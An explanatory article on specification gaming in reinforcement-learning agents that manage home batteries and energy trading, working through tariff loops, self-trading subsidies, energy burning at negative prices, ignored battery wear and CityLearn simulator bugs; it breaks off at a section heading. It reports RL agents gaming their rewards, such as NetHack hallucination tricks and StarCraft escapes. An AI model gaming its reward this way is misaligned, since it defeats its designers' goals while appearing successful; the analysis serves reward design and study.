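# Specification gaming in energy-management reinforcement learning: how agents exploit tariffs and price signals

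## How an energy agent is trained, and what counts as gaming its reward

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective while defeating the objective's purpose. It can occur in energy management when a program, called the agent, is trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. For an agent that runs a home battery, heats an office or bids in an electricity market, that reward is usually money. Its designers want cheaper supply, a steadier grid and less waste, and they rely on tariffs to express those goals in euros. A tariff sets what a customer pays for electricity from the grid and receives for electricity sent back. Because tariffs reflect the designers' goals only partly, a policy, the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, can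 earn money without achieving those goals.

### One house, one battery

An agent might control a battery in a house with solar panels and a grid connection. The battery holds 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and charges or discharges at up to 5 kilowatts (kW). Its round-trip efficiency is 0.9, meaning that 90% of the energy put into it comes out again. Once an hour, the agent observes the battery's state of charge (the energy now stored in it), the time of day, the import price of a kWh bought from the grid, the export price of a kWh sold to the grid, and the latest readings of solar output and household demand. Its action is how much energy to add to or draw from the battery over the next hour.

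Write $E_t$ for the state of charge at the start of hour $t$, $c_t$ for the energy sent to the battery in that hour and $d_t$ for the energy drawn from it, all in kWh. Then

$$E_{t+1} = E_t + 0.9\,c_t - d_t, \qquad 0 \le E_t \le 10, \qquad 0 \le c_t,\, d_t \le 5,$$

and in any one hour at least one of $c_t$ and $d_t$ is zero. This version books the whole loss when the battery charges. Other simulators split the loss between charging and discharging, but ten kWh in still gives nine out.

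The grid supplies whatever the house lacks and takes whatever is left over. With household demand $L_t$ and solar output $S_t$, the exchange with the grid is

$$n_t = L_t - S_t + c_t - d_t,$$

positive when the house imports and negative when it exports. The bill for the hour, $B_t$, and the reward, $r_t$, follow from the two prices:

$$B_t = p^{\text{imp}}_t \max(n_t, 0) - p^{\text{exp}}_t \max(-n_t, 0), \qquad r_t = -B_t.$$

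The reward is the negative of the bill. Training aims to maximize the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the simulator from reset to end.

Suppose a kWh from the grid costs €0.10 at three in the morning and €0.30 at seven in the evening. Sending 5 kWh to the battery at night adds €0.50 to the bill and 4.5 kWh to the state of charge. In the evening, those 4.5 kWh replace imports worth €1.35, so the day's bill is €0.85 lower. Buying electricity when it is cheap and selling or using it when it is expensive is called arbitrage. With this battery, arbitrage pays whenever the later price is more than about 11 per cent above the earlier one, because the price difference has to cover the energy lost in charging.

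An untrained policy charges and discharges more or less at random. The night purchase costs €0.50 and brings no return until sixteen hours later, so the training algorithm cannot judge an action by its immediate reward. Instead, it estimates how much total reward usually follows from a given situation, and adjusts the policy to choose actions that beat this estimate more often. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm in this field, makes these adjustments in small steps to keep learning stable. Over thousands of simulated days, the policy shifts towards buying at night if that lowers the total bill. Power stations, cables and carbon dioxide can influence the policy only through prices or through another term that a designer adds to the reward.

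### A published reward, and why it is made of prices

Researchers' own environments follow the same plan in more detail. Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*, a suite of simulated tasks for testing learning algorithms, include a microgrid: an Italian home with a 3 kW solar installation, a lithium-ion battery and a grid connection. The agent acts every hour. It observes the battery's charge and temperature, both prices, the time of day and year, and the previous hour's demand and solar output, since the current values are still unknown at that point. The reward has three parts,

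$$r_t = r_{\text{trad}} + r_{\text{deg}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{clip}}.$$

The trading term $r_{\text{trad}}$ is income from energy sold minus the cost of energy bought, the same bill as in the house above. The term $r_{\text{deg}}$ charges for battery wear by dividing the capacity lost during the hour by the total loss that ends the battery's useful life, then multiplying by a replacement cost of €3,000. If the battery's life ends at 80 per cent of its original capacity, each percentage point lost costs the agent €150, and the charges over the battery's whole life add up to the price of a new one. The last term penalises requests that would push the battery past its limits, with an adjustable weight $\lambda$. On 28 test households, a PPO agent made more profit than four simple rules, though its results varied widely.

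The permitted actions matter as much as the prices. The agent chooses a fraction between 0 and 1 of the net power, which is solar output minus demand. When there is a surplus, that fraction charges the battery and the rest goes to the grid. When there is a deficit, the battery supplies that fraction and the grid supplies the rest. The battery therefore never charges from the grid or sells to it, so the night purchase described above is impossible. The selling price is also always below the buying price. These limits leave the agent little room for strange trades, even ones its reward might encourage in a less restricted microgrid.

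Energy-management rewards use money partly because a reward has to be a single number, and money already puts different things on one scale. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, the representative reward combines the cost of electricity under a time-varying tariff with a penalty for rooms outside their comfort range, with a weight on each. The weights determine how much discomfort counts the same as a euro of electricity, and the agent maximises the formula exactly as written. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark built from industrial planning problems, includes a storage task from a grid operator's perspective. The reward is minus the total cost of generator fuel, stopgap generation to keep supply and demand in balance, and cutting customers off.

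In principle, prices also carry information about the state of the grid. The wholesale price of electricity rises when expensive plants have to run and falls when wind or sun is plentiful. Designers who base the reward on the electricity bill can therefore reasonably hope that the agent will relieve the grid by moving consumption from expensive hours to cheap ones, even though it never measures the grid directly.

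A household tariff tracks the real cost of electricity less closely, though. In the Gym4ReaL data, the selling price already includes fixed fees, and the buying price adds a surcharge for taxes and the supplier's charges. Suppose that €0.12 of a €0.30 import price is tax. Using a kWh of stored solar power at home saves the household the full €0.30, but €0.12 of that is lost tax revenue rather than a saving in fuel. A fuel-cost reward like the one in *SafeOR-Gym* is closer to the real cost, but the owner of a home battery earns nothing for saving someone else's fuel, so designers of home systems mostly base the reward on the bill.

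### Specification gaming and its two kinds of flaw

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the usual definition: a behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its main example is a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block upside down, which also raised its bottom face and was easier than lifting and placing the block.

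They use "specification" broadly, to cover the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main formula, so a mistake in a simulated battery is as much a part of the specification as a mistake in the bill. They also trace the trouble to the specification and not to the learning algorithm, which worked correctly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) goes further and objects to the words "hacking" and "gaming" because they imply the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed formula. The objection is fair, but the terms are still in common use.

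An agent can perform badly without gaming its reward. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the best-known public list of cases, uses the term only for behaviours that are clearly hacks and excludes solutions that are merely poor. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Battery Dispatch Optimisation*, for example, Schonenberg, Mathur and colleagues trained several algorithms to run the battery of a house in The Hague. One of them, a Deep Q-Network, first improved and then collapsed to roughly the score of a house with neither battery nor solar panels, because its estimates of future reward diverged. The agent failed at its own objective as well as its designers', so this was not gaming. An agent that games its reward scores well, which makes the failure harder to notice.

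*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising machine behaviour and sorts the reward hacking among them into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward is flawed, so valid behaviour scores well without serving the goal. In the second, the environment leaves out a constraint that its designers took for granted. Experiments with the video game StarCraft II supplied an example of each. The flawed reward was for damage to enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents learned to delay killing these units so that they could damage the shields again after they recovered. In the other experiment, the reward for winning was sensible, but the environment didn't stop the agents from running out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. When they did, the game's built-in program took over and fought well,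 and the agents collected the reward.

The distinction matters mostly for choosing a fix. A flawed reward needs a new formula, while a missing constraint needs a change to the simulator. In the home-battery example, a tariff that paid more for exports than it charged for imports would be a flaw in the reward, since the battery could behave correctly and still earn money by moving energy back and forth for no purpose. Omitting the lower limit $E_t \ge 0$ from the simulator would be a flaw in the environment, since the agent could sell energy the battery never held, even if the price were correct. Dharna and colleagues concede that the line is fuzzy. The StarCraft researchers stopped the agents from escaping by changing the simulator's boundary, but if they had penalised the agents for leaving instead, the same behaviour would have counted as a problem with the reward.

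### When profit is only arbitrage

Battery researchers use the word "exploitation" for behaviour they want. When Schonenberg and colleagues write that their best agent could still gain from "grid tariff exploitation", they mean that it missed some cheap hours in which it should have charged. Treating every clever profit as suspect would make the whole field suspect, including the €0.85 that the house above saves in a day.

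Whether that saving counts as gaming also depends on the system's purpose, because the reward is the same whatever the purpose is. The house bought 5 kWh to replace 4.5, so the battery raised its total consumption by half a kWh. If the purpose is cheaper supply, and the night price is low because electricity is cheap to produce at night, the trade serves it. The same trade works against the purpose every day if the aim is to use less energy.

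The Hague experiment is a real example of this ambiguity. The house had solar panels, a battery and a heat pump as its only appliance, and it paid hourly day-ahead prices. Schonenberg and colleagues said at the outset that they wanted high use of the solar power, low costs, a smaller carbon footprint and less load on the grid. Their reward included the cost of electricity and a charge for battery wear, but no term for solar use. They compared the learned agents with a conventional optimiser that had perfect forecasts for the next twelve hours. The table gives their results for five test months.

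| | Monthly cost | Solar power used | Electricity from the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| House without battery or panels | €89.07 | 0% | 8.73 MWh |
| Best learned agent | €80.78 | 76.5% | 8.35 MWh |
| Optimiser with perfect foresight | €79.87 | 64.0% | 8.38 MWh |

The optimiser had the best score but wasted more solar power. Schonenberg and colleagues explain that the battery cannot charge and discharge at the same time, and prices tend to be higher during the day, so an hour of discharging at noon can be worth more than an hour of storing solar power. They conclude that wasting solar power is sometimes optimal, which is true under their reward but fits poorly with their first aim.

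This schedule is at most a mild case of gaming. It cut the cost, which was also an aim, and over five months it drew only about 30 kWh more from the grid than the best learned agent. Whether it raised or lowered carbon emissions depends on which power stations ran in the hours it chose, which the experiment did not measure. But if the designer cared most about solar use, rewarding a lower bill pushed the best-scoring schedule in the wrong direction. The schedule falls somewhere in the middle of the spectrum Krakovna and colleagues describe, which runs from welcome to unwelcome unexpected solutions. They admit they have no objective way to tell the two apart.

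*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* describes a test that estimates the total reward of a run containing the suspicious behaviour, then changes the run as little as possible to remove that behaviour and estimates the total again. If the worse run earns more, there is probably a loophole. In The Hague, one could pick a sunny hour when the optimiser let solar power go, have the battery store it instead, and recompute the following day's bill. Someone still has to judge which run is worse, and they can't use the bill to decide because the bill is what is being tested.

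### Observed, searched and derived cases

The evidence for claims about energy agents varies widely in strength and can be divided into three classes. A case is observed if the exploit appeared in training without anyone asking for it. The standard example from outside energy is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players and never finished the race. A case is searched if somebody set an agent to look for exploits and it found one. This proves that an optimiser can find the loophole, but ordinary training might never do so. A case is derived if it follows from the rules by arithmetic but nobody has reported a trained agent doing it.

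A derived case of gaming can matter even if no agent has yet shown the behaviour. The arithmetic may be correct but the behaviour never appear, either because the permitted actions rule it out or because the agent never happens to try the right sequence. Stronger training can make the agent more likely to find that sequence. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the dungeon game NetHack whose task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Every monster on the screen then kept changing its appearance, and when a neighbouring monster happened to look like the Oracle, the environment recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had missed this loophole, and this one found it, probably because it explored more widely. Krakovna and colleagues had predicted in 2020 that a very good algorithm might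 find an intricate wrong solution that a weaker one would never reach.

Observed cases of specification gaming in energy management are very rare on the public record. One copy of the public list *Specification Gaming Examples* has 62 entries, the newest from 2021, and none concerns an electricity price, a battery or a power grid. The closest entries describe simulated creatures that obtained free energy from faults in a physics engine. Some clapped their body parts together, and others sank into the floor between two time steps and let the simulator push them out. A badly modelled battery has similar faults, but the creatures were not rewarded per kWh.

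The cases of gaming in *AI Finds A Way* don't involve a battery, tariff or electricity market either. The nearest one comes from nuclear fusion, where a learned controller had to hold a plasma steady inside a tokamak, a ring-shaped reactor that confines hot gas with magnetic coils. It astonished the physicists by doing this for two seconds on real hardware, but it used coils that were there for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, so the team removed the coils from the agent's set of actions and retrained it. Every engineer involved knew that such strain was a problem, but nobody had written it down, much as a battery simulator may leave out wear.

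The record may be this thin because exploits are rare, but there are other possible reasons. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, which covers a field where published loopholes are also scarce, suggests that most designers arrive at their rewards by trial and error, fixing the blatant loopholes they see and publishing the version that works. Energy researchers probably do the same. Dharna and colleagues note that such stories mostly circulate as anecdotes, and 16 of their 26 accounts had never been documented before. Exploits may also be harder to notice in energy management. Anyone who watches the CoastRunners boat catch fire on its tenth lap can see that something is wrong, whereas a battery agent that has found a hole in its tariff produces a jagged load curve and a low bill.

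*Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) is a diagnostic checklist for reward and environment flaws in simulators of electric-car charging. A flaw counts as an observed case of specification gaming only once a trained policy has exploited it.

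## Trading loops that pay for moving energy in a circle

If the export price is far enough above the import price, an energy agent can make money by repeatedly buying electricity, storing it for an hour and selling it back. Each cycle turns some of the energy into heat, and nobody uses the rest.

For each kWh it buys, the battery pays the import price $p^{\text{imp}}$. With a round-trip efficiency of $\eta$, it later sells $\eta$ kWh at the export price $p^{\text{exp}}$. The profit per kWh bought is $\eta\,p^{\text{exp}} - p^{\text{imp}}$, so the loop pays whenever

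$$\eta\,p^{\text{exp}} > p^{\text{imp}}.$$

With an import price fixed at €0.15 per kWh and an export price fixed at €0.20, the 10 kWh battery from the earlier example, with its efficiency of 0.9, can make a profit even if household demand and solar output are zero. In one hour it buys 5 kWh for €0.75, which adds 4.5 kWh to its state of charge. In the next hour it sells those 4.5 kWh for €0.90. Twelve rounds fit into a day, so the battery buys 60 kWh for €9.00 and sells 54 kWh for €10.80. It ends the day as full as it began, with a profit of €1.80 and 6 kWh wasted.

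The money comes from the supplier. If generating a kWh costs €0.10 at any hour, the supplier loses €1.80 on the trades and spends another €0.60 generating the 6 kWh that the battery wasted. The owner gains €1.80 and the supplier loses €2.40, a net loss of €0.60 overall. Household demand makes the loop less profitable, because electricity used at home only replaces imports at €0.15 per kWh. With a steady demand of half a kWh per hour, each two-hour round earns 12.5 cents instead of 15.

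This loop is a derived case that makes money at any export price above 16.7 cents. The test needs only two prices and an efficiency, so a program can apply it to a whole tariff before training starts. In some simulators, including the Gym4ReaL microgrid, the prices make the loop unprofitable. *A Digital Twin-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Vehicle-to-Grid Coordination* (2025), which simulates electric cars that can feed power back to the grid, sets the selling price equal to the buying price in each period. When those prices are positive, the loop would need an efficiency above 1 to make money.

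### Why useful arbitrage passes the same test

The night purchase in the earlier example also satisfies the inequality, because 0.9 times the evening price of €0.30 is €0.27, which is above the night price of €0.10. Any profitable trade through a battery satisfies it, so the inequality can't be used to distinguish a loop from arbitrage that helps the grid.

The difference lies in the cost of supply. If $v_t$ is the real cost of supplying one more kWh in hour $t$, a battery that buys a kWh in hour $t$ and sells what is left in hour $s$ saves the system $\eta v_s - v_t$. This is the formula for the owner's profit, with costs in place of prices. If evening electricity comes from an expensive plant and night electricity from a cheap one, the owner and the system both gain. In the loop, supply costs €0.10 per kWh both when the battery buys and when it sells, so each kWh bought costs the system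 one cent and earns the owner three.

Ju and Crozier (2024), in *Learning a Local Trading Strategy*, give an example of prices that follow costs fairly well. They trained agents to run a 400 MWh battery beside a solar plant at three places in California. The agents were rewarded only for profit and traded at the local wholesale price, which reflects the value of one more unit of generation at that place and time. In a summer test at two sites near Los Angeles, the power they sent out followed local demand, whereas a simple rule of buying below one price and selling above another mostly followed solar output. The agents never observed demand, but they served it because the price reflected it. This is the result one would hope for from useful arbitrage, though two sites are a small sample.

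Whether a loop appears in a calculation also depends on whose money the calculation maximises. Li, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Further Discussions on Sufficient Conditions for Exact Relaxation of Complementarity Constraints*, study a grid operator that collects a fee for the energy batteries take and pays for the energy they return. When the payment exceeds the fee divided by the round-trip efficiency, each round makes money for the battery's owner and loses money for the operator. They prove that the operator's cheapest plan then never charges and discharges a battery at once, provided the local price of electricity isn't negative.

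The loop can also benefit the operator. In a numerical example that Li and colleagues cite, the fee was 24 and the payment 25 per unit of energy, and the fee was at least as high as the local value of electricity. The operator's best plan included charging and discharging at the same time, because it collected the fee on all the energy that went in and paid only for what came out. This is a searched case, since a solver finds such loopholes by looking for the best plan the model permits, without any learning.

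### Feed-in tariffs and retail credit

Export prices are most likely to exceed import prices under feed-in tariffs, which pay households a fixed price for solar power sent to the grid. In Queensland, Australia, the Solar Bonus Scheme pays 44 Australian cents per kWh for surplus solar electricity. The scheme had helped more than 280,000 homes and small businesses install panels, according to the Queensland Government (2018). Customers who applied before 10 July 2012 keep that rate until 1 July 2028, according to SolarQuotes' *Queensland Legacy 44c Solar Feed In Tariff Rule Change Update*.

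The notes to the Queensland Government's *Electricity and Other Legislation (Batteries and Premium Feed-in Tariff) Amendment Bill 2017* explain that customers were meant to use their solar power at home first and export only the excess. Energy Matters' *Queensland amends law to stop exploitation of Solar Bonus Scheme* describes homes that instead ran on battery power while their panels fed the grid at the premium rate. The energy minister, Mark Bailey, called this "gaming the system".

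Suppose such a home charges its battery from the grid at night for 25 cents per kWh. By day the battery runs the home, and each kWh it supplies frees a kWh of solar energy for export at 44 cents. With an efficiency of 0.9, each kWh bought at night brings in 39.6 cents the next day, a profit of 14.6 cents. The panels generate no more than before, and the grid supplies the energy lost in the battery. The household bill in the earlier example would already reward this trick, because it depends only on the net exchange with the grid.

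In June 2017 the Queensland Government (2017) announced three conditions for customers who wanted to add batteries or extra panels and keep the 44 cents. They had to check with their network company first, make sure the additions couldn't export to the grid, and use them only when the original panels weren't operating, for example at night. The export ban stops a battery from selling grid electricity as if it were solar power. The restriction on daytime use was also needed because the battery in the trick above never exports anything. Parliament took up the bill again in 2018.

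Householders used this loophole, so we can only infer that a trained agent would too. That inference rests on more than arithmetic, though, because the scheme's customers found the loophole worth buying equipment for.

Net metering credits each exported kWh at the retail price. If that price is the same all day, a loop loses 10 per cent of its money on every round. If the price varies, a battery can charge from the grid in cheap hours and export for credit in expensive ones, and the retail price may vary more than the cost of supply. Suppose electricity retails at €0.24 off-peak and €0.30 at peak, but costs €0.10 and €0.11 to generate. Each kWh bought off-peak then earns the owner 3 cents and costs the system a tenth of a cent. If the rest of the price difference reflects crowded power lines at peak times, the trade may still be useful. If it is only a tax or a supplier's margin, the trade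 is still a loop, with the purchase and sale at different times of day. Denying retail credit to grid-charged energy would prevent it, as would a simulator that lets the battery charge only from solar panels. This case is also derived.

### Selling to oneself

In a local energy market, neighbours sell electricity to one another. Suppose the organiser subsidises each trade to encourage this, so that buyers pay €0.15 per kWh and sellers receive €0.20. Someone with two accounts can sell from one to the other and keep the difference of €0.05 per kWh. If the market doesn't compare trades with meter readings, they can earn €5 by recording 100 kWh of sales without moving any energy.

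Meter checks make the trick more expensive but don't necessarily end it. Suppose each account belongs to a house with the battery described above. House A discharges 5 kWh, which house B buys and stores as 4.5 kWh. House B then sells this energy back, and A stores 4.05 kWh. The two houses have traded 9.5 kWh and collected a subsidy of 47.5 cents. A's battery is 0.95 kWh emptier, and refilling it from the grid at €0.15 per kWh costs about 16 cents, so the round earns almost 32 cents. An agent rewarded for lowering the houses' combined bill would have a reason to learn this.

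The loop doesn't require the houses to have a common owner. After the cost of refilling, A gains about 17 cents and B gains 15, so two agents with separate rewards could both profit. Merging accounts that belong to one person would stop self-trading but wouldn't stop separate owners from running the loop. This case is derived and depends on a subsidy large enough to cover the battery losses. Without one, payments between two accounts of the same owner cancel out, and the losses make each round unprofitable.

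### Burning energy at negative prices

Wholesale electricity prices sometimes fall below zero, so buyers are paid to take electricity. *Pricing and Remunerating Electricity Storage Flexibility Using Virtual Links* (2022) attributes this to inflexible parts of the power system, such as power stations that can't change their output quickly. Negative prices are no longer rare. *Sufficient Conditions for the Exact Relaxation of Complementarity Constraints for Storages* (2023) cites their share as nearly 10 per cent in the Texas real-time market in February 2022.

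With one price $p$ for buying and selling, the loop condition becomes $\eta p > p$. If the battery has losses, no positive price satisfies this condition, but every negative price does. At a negative price, the operator is paid for each kWh the battery takes and pays for each kWh it returns, and the battery returns fewer than it took.

Suppose the price is −€50 per MWh and a simulated battery with an efficiency of 0.81 charges at 1 MW for an hour. If the model also lets it discharge during that hour, it can return 0.81 MWh and lose the other 0.19 MWh, leaving its state of charge unchanged. It receives €50 for the energy it takes and pays €40.50 for the energy it returns, a profit of €9.50. Charging alone would earn the full €50, but only until the battery is full, whereas charging and discharging together can continue for as long as the price stays negative.

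No real battery can charge and discharge at the same moment. Many optimisation models permit it because forbidding it makes the problem much harder to solve, and modellers can often show that the best schedule wouldn't do it anyway. For example, Wang and Zhang (2017) show in Lemma 1 of *Energy Storage Arbitrage in Real-Time Markets via Reinforcement Learning* that an optimal schedule never does both at once.

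Their own profit formula shows which assumption the lemma needs. They write $c_t$ for the energy that enters the battery, $d_t$ for the energy that leaves it, and $\eta_c$ and $\eta_d$ for the efficiencies of charging and discharging, both below 1. The profit in one period is

$$p_t\left(\eta_d\, d_t - \frac{c_t}{\eta_c}\right).$$

If $c_t$ and $d_t$ both increase by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, the stored energy doesn't change, and the profit changes by $p_t\,\varepsilon\,(\eta_d - 1/\eta_c)$. The term in parentheses is always negative; with both efficiencies at 0.9 it is about −0.21. Charging and discharging at once therefore loses money at a positive price, as the lemma requires, but makes no difference at a price of zero and earns money at a negative price. The lemma holds only for positive prices, an assumption that Wang and Zhang don't state.

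The omission didn't harm their trained agent, because it could only charge at full power, discharge at full power or wait. That restriction applied under both of its rewards, one based on the current price and the other on the gap from an average price. Ju and Crozier gave their agents a similar choice to buy, sell or wait, and also argue that buying and selling at once "would never be optimal". In their example, a battery that sells 1 MWh uses about 1.1 MWh of stored energy if it only discharges, and about 1.2 MWh if it discharges 1.5 MWh and charges 0.5 MWh. The second option is worse as long as stored energy is valuable. When the price is negative and the battery is full, empty space is worth more than stored energy, so the second option is better.

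*Sufficient A Priori Conditions for the Linear Relaxation* (Prat, Lusby and Pinson, 2025) identifies when a battery's best schedule charges and discharges at the same time. This happens when the battery has losses and the price is negative, unless the battery can charge or discharge at full power for the whole period. A battery that fills up during a run of negative prices will therefore usually be affected. The paper tests this on Danish prices from 2023, with an efficiency of 0.9 in each direction. On 25 March, which had four negative hours in a row, a 1 MWh battery with a power of 0.6 MW charged and discharged simultaneously in some of those hours. A slower 0.2 MW battery did not, because it could charge at full power throughout.

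The year's longest run of negative prices lasted 32 hours, and even a battery that needed 31 hours to fill charged and discharged at the same time in the first and last hours of that run. The house battery in the earlier example fills in just over two hours. A solver found these cases, not a trained agent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Energy Storage Arbitrage*, Cao, Harrold and colleagues added on/off variables to the conventional optimiser they compared with their agent, to stop the optimiser from dumping energy in this way.

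Forbidding simultaneous charging and discharging doesn't remove the incentive to waste energy. At a steady price of −€50 per MWh, a real battery can earn €50 by charging for one hour, then pay €40.50 to discharge in the next. It makes the same €9.50 profit in two hours instead of one. An agent that can only buy, sell or wait could also learn this pattern, so the slower version is a derived case even for simulators that model the battery correctly.

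### When a negative price makes waste useful

Burning energy at a negative price may not count as gaming, because the price is an offer to pay for consumption and the battery consumes. Li and colleagues support this view indirectly by explaining that wasting energy raises the cost of running the grid when the local price is zero or higher, since extra demand then tends to raise that cost. This argument doesn't apply when the price is below zero. If a slow power station can't reduce its output in time and a price of −€50 per MWh reflects the cost of that, consuming another 0.19 MWh saves the system €9.50, the same amount the battery earns.

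The argument works for a real battery that alternates between charging and discharging, but not for a simulated battery that does both at once, because the real one won't consume that energy. A grid operator who relied on the simulation would see 0.19 MW less demand than expected, and an investor would overestimate the battery's income.

Comparing the battery with an outdoor electric heater tests the objection. At −€50 per MWh, a 1 MW heater earns €50 an hour, more than five times what the battery earns by charging and discharging at once, without wearing out a battery. A designer who would be happy with the heater wants consumption and has no reason to call the battery's behaviour gaming. If the designer would object to the heater because the aim was to save energy, the same objection applies to the battery.

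The cause of the negative price also matters. Suppose a wind farm receives a subsidy of €60 for every MWh it generates and could stop its turbines at no cost. At a price of −€50, it will keep generating because it still makes €10 per MWh. If a battery wastes 0.19 MWh of the wind farm's output, the subsidy pays out €11.40 for that energy, of which €9.50 goes to the battery and €1.90 to the wind farm. Stopping the turbines would have served everyone else just as well. The negative price here comes from the subsidy and doesn't reflect any cost that more consumption would avoid.

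Kittel and Schill (2021), in *Renewable Energy Targets and Unintended Storage Cycling*, found a similar effect in models used to plan national power systems. These models find the cheapest mix of power stations and storage that meets a target, such as an 80 per cent share of renewable energy. When there is more wind and solar power than anyone needs, it often makes sense to switch some of it off. But if the target counts all renewable generation and doesn't fully account for storage losses, the model can meet it at lower cost by wasting the surplus in storage. With a storage efficiency of 80 per cent, it charges 10 MWh and discharges 8 MWh at the same time. The 2 MWh lost count towards the target although no customer used them.

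Kittel and Schill list 18 European models and model applications, and developers or users confirmed the effect in 12 of them. They stress that it doesn't occur in real storage. The effect is a clear searched case because the target was meant to replace fossil fuels, and wasting energy inside a storage plant doesn't replace any.

### Cycling for tiny price differences when wear is free

Every round through a battery also uses up some of its life. If the reward leaves this out, any price difference that covers the energy losses looks profitable. Write $w$ for the cost of wear per kWh that the battery delivers. The condition for a worthwhile trade then becomes

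$$\eta\,(p^{\text{exp}} - w) > p^{\text{imp}}.$$

Suppose the 10 kWh battery costs €3,000 and lasts for 4,000 full cycles. It delivers 40,000 kWh over its life, so each kWh delivered costs 7.5 cents in wear. An agent that ignores wear will buy at 20 cents to sell at 22.3 cents. Trading a full battery's worth of energy this way earns less than one cent but causes 75 cents of wear. The loop at the start of this section also loses money, because its daily profit of €1.80 comes with €4.05 of wear. At 5.4 full cycles a day, the battery would last about two years. These derived figures show how an agent could report a profit every day while its owner loses money.

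Trading profits can be small. In *An application of reinforcement learning to residential energy storage under real-time pricing* (2021), trained agents earned about 27 cents a day running a 13.5 kWh home battery on prices that typically varied by a couple of cents a day. At a wear cost of 7.5 cents per kWh, one full cycle of that battery would cost about a dollar.

In a Delft University of Technology study, *Learning to control a battery through reinforcement*, Neves, Čović and Cremer (2025) simulated a 7 kWh home battery and followed trained agents until it wore out. The battery traded on Portuguese hourly prices, rescaled to run from 0 to 10 cents. The main part of the reward was proportional to the gap between the current price and the day's median, so charging even slightly below the median earned a small positive reward. Other terms penalised breaking the battery's charge limits, ending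 the day with a different charge from the start, and making a loss over the day, but none penalised battery wear.

Neves and colleagues compared three situations. In the first, they trained an agent on a battery that never aged and measured its income on that same battery. In the second, they repeated the same agent's actions on a battery that lost capacity with use. In the third, they trained an agent that could observe the ageing and had to work within the shrinking capacity. The agents rarely ended a day with the charge they had started with, so the researchers corrected the results for the difference. The table shows the corrected averages over ten runs.

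| | Days of operation | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and measured without ageing | 3,423 | €367 |
| Same actions on an ageing battery | 3,423 | €321 |
| Trained with ageing visible | 4,110 | €352 |

The agent that could observe the ageing avoided charging the battery to its maximum, and the battery lasted about 20 per cent longer, nearly two extra years. Its daily income was slightly lower, at 8.6 cents against 9.4, but it earned for longer. The longer battery life is better supported than the difference in total income, which is uncertain because it is smaller than the variation between runs.

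The extra wear in the second situation is an observed case of an agent running up a cost that its reward left out. It isn't strictly a loop, because buying and selling prices were the same. The agent that saw the ageing wasn't charged for wear either; it only had less capacity to work with. In both cases the total income would cover less than an eighth of the price of a €3,000 battery, and that income is overstated because it leaves out the energy lost in charging and discharging. At the rescaled prices, the average trade would have made a loss if the reward had included the cost of replacing such a battery.

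Wear matters less where price swings are larger. Cao and colleagues trained an agent on British wholesale prices from 2015 and tested it on prices from 2016. Their reward subtracted a wear cost for every unit of power moved in or out of the battery. They updated this cost after each simulated week, using the battery's lost capacity and the price of a new one. Leaving the wear cost out changed the year's profit by only 5.13 per cent.

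Electric cars raise the same problem, but the battery belongs to the driver. *EV2Gym* (Orfanoudakis, Diaz-Londono and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator in which agents can learn to charge cars and feed power from them back to the grid. As a derived example, suppose the reward in such a simulator were the charging station's profit alone. With an efficiency of 0.9, an agent that buys a kWh at 20 cents and sells what the car's battery returns at 25 cents per kWh would earn the station 2.5 cents. If wear costs 7.5 cents per kWh delivered, as in the example above, the driver would lose almost 7 cents of battery life on the same trade.

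## Errors and gaps in the simulated battery and the simulated bill

The loops described so far can pay even when the simulated battery behaves correctly. Simulators also contain mistakes, and training in a simulator gives an agent no way to distinguish them from real battery behaviour. If the simulated battery delivers more energy than it should, or the bill omits a cost, training favours a policy that profits from the error.

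CityLearn, an open-source simulator of buildings with batteries, solar panels and heating equipment, has an unusually detailed public record of such mistakes, because its developers ran competitions on it and repaired it while people were competing. *The CityLearn Challenge 2022* (Nweye, Nagy and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which 655 participants were asked to control the batteries in a simulated neighbourhood based on 17 real houses in Fontana, California. They could submit trained agents, conventional optimisers or hand-written rules. The score divided the neighbourhood's electricity cost and carbon emissions by what they would have been without battery control, so lower was better. The last phase added a grid score for keeping the neighbourhood's demand steady. Lists of posts on AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, show several bug-fix releases between 21 July and 15 August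 2022.

### A battery that stayed worn

A simulated battery in CityLearn loses capacity with each cycle, and the documentation gives the default loss as 0.001 per cent of total capacity. Resetting the simulator for a new episode should restore the battery's original capacity, but in the summer of 2022 it didn't.

In *Dynamic normalization inside the env*, the participant joseph_amigo reported that a trained agent earned about 15 per cent less reward in a fresh copy of the simulator than in the copy used for training, with the same network and settings. joseph_amigo first suspected that the simulator was rescaling its numbers, then found that the battery's capacity wasn't resetting. The organisers fixed this in version 1.3.4, which AIcrowd dates to 2 August.

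At the default rate and one cycle a day, a one-year episode removes less than 0.4 per cent of the capacity. If the capacity is not reset between episodes, 100 episodes remove more than a third of it, and after about 274 episodes none is left. Another participant in the thread had got the error message "storage capacity cannot be less than zero".

The agent gained nothing useful from this fault. It scored higher in training than in a fresh simulator, but a shrinking battery is no obvious advantage. More likely, the scores differed because the agent had adapted to the worn battery. CityLearn's actions are fractions of the battery's capacity, so a policy trained on a battery worn down from 6.4 to 4.8 kWh would learn that "charge by half" means 2.4 kWh, when on a new battery it means 3.2 kWh.

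### Could the battery hold more than its capacity?

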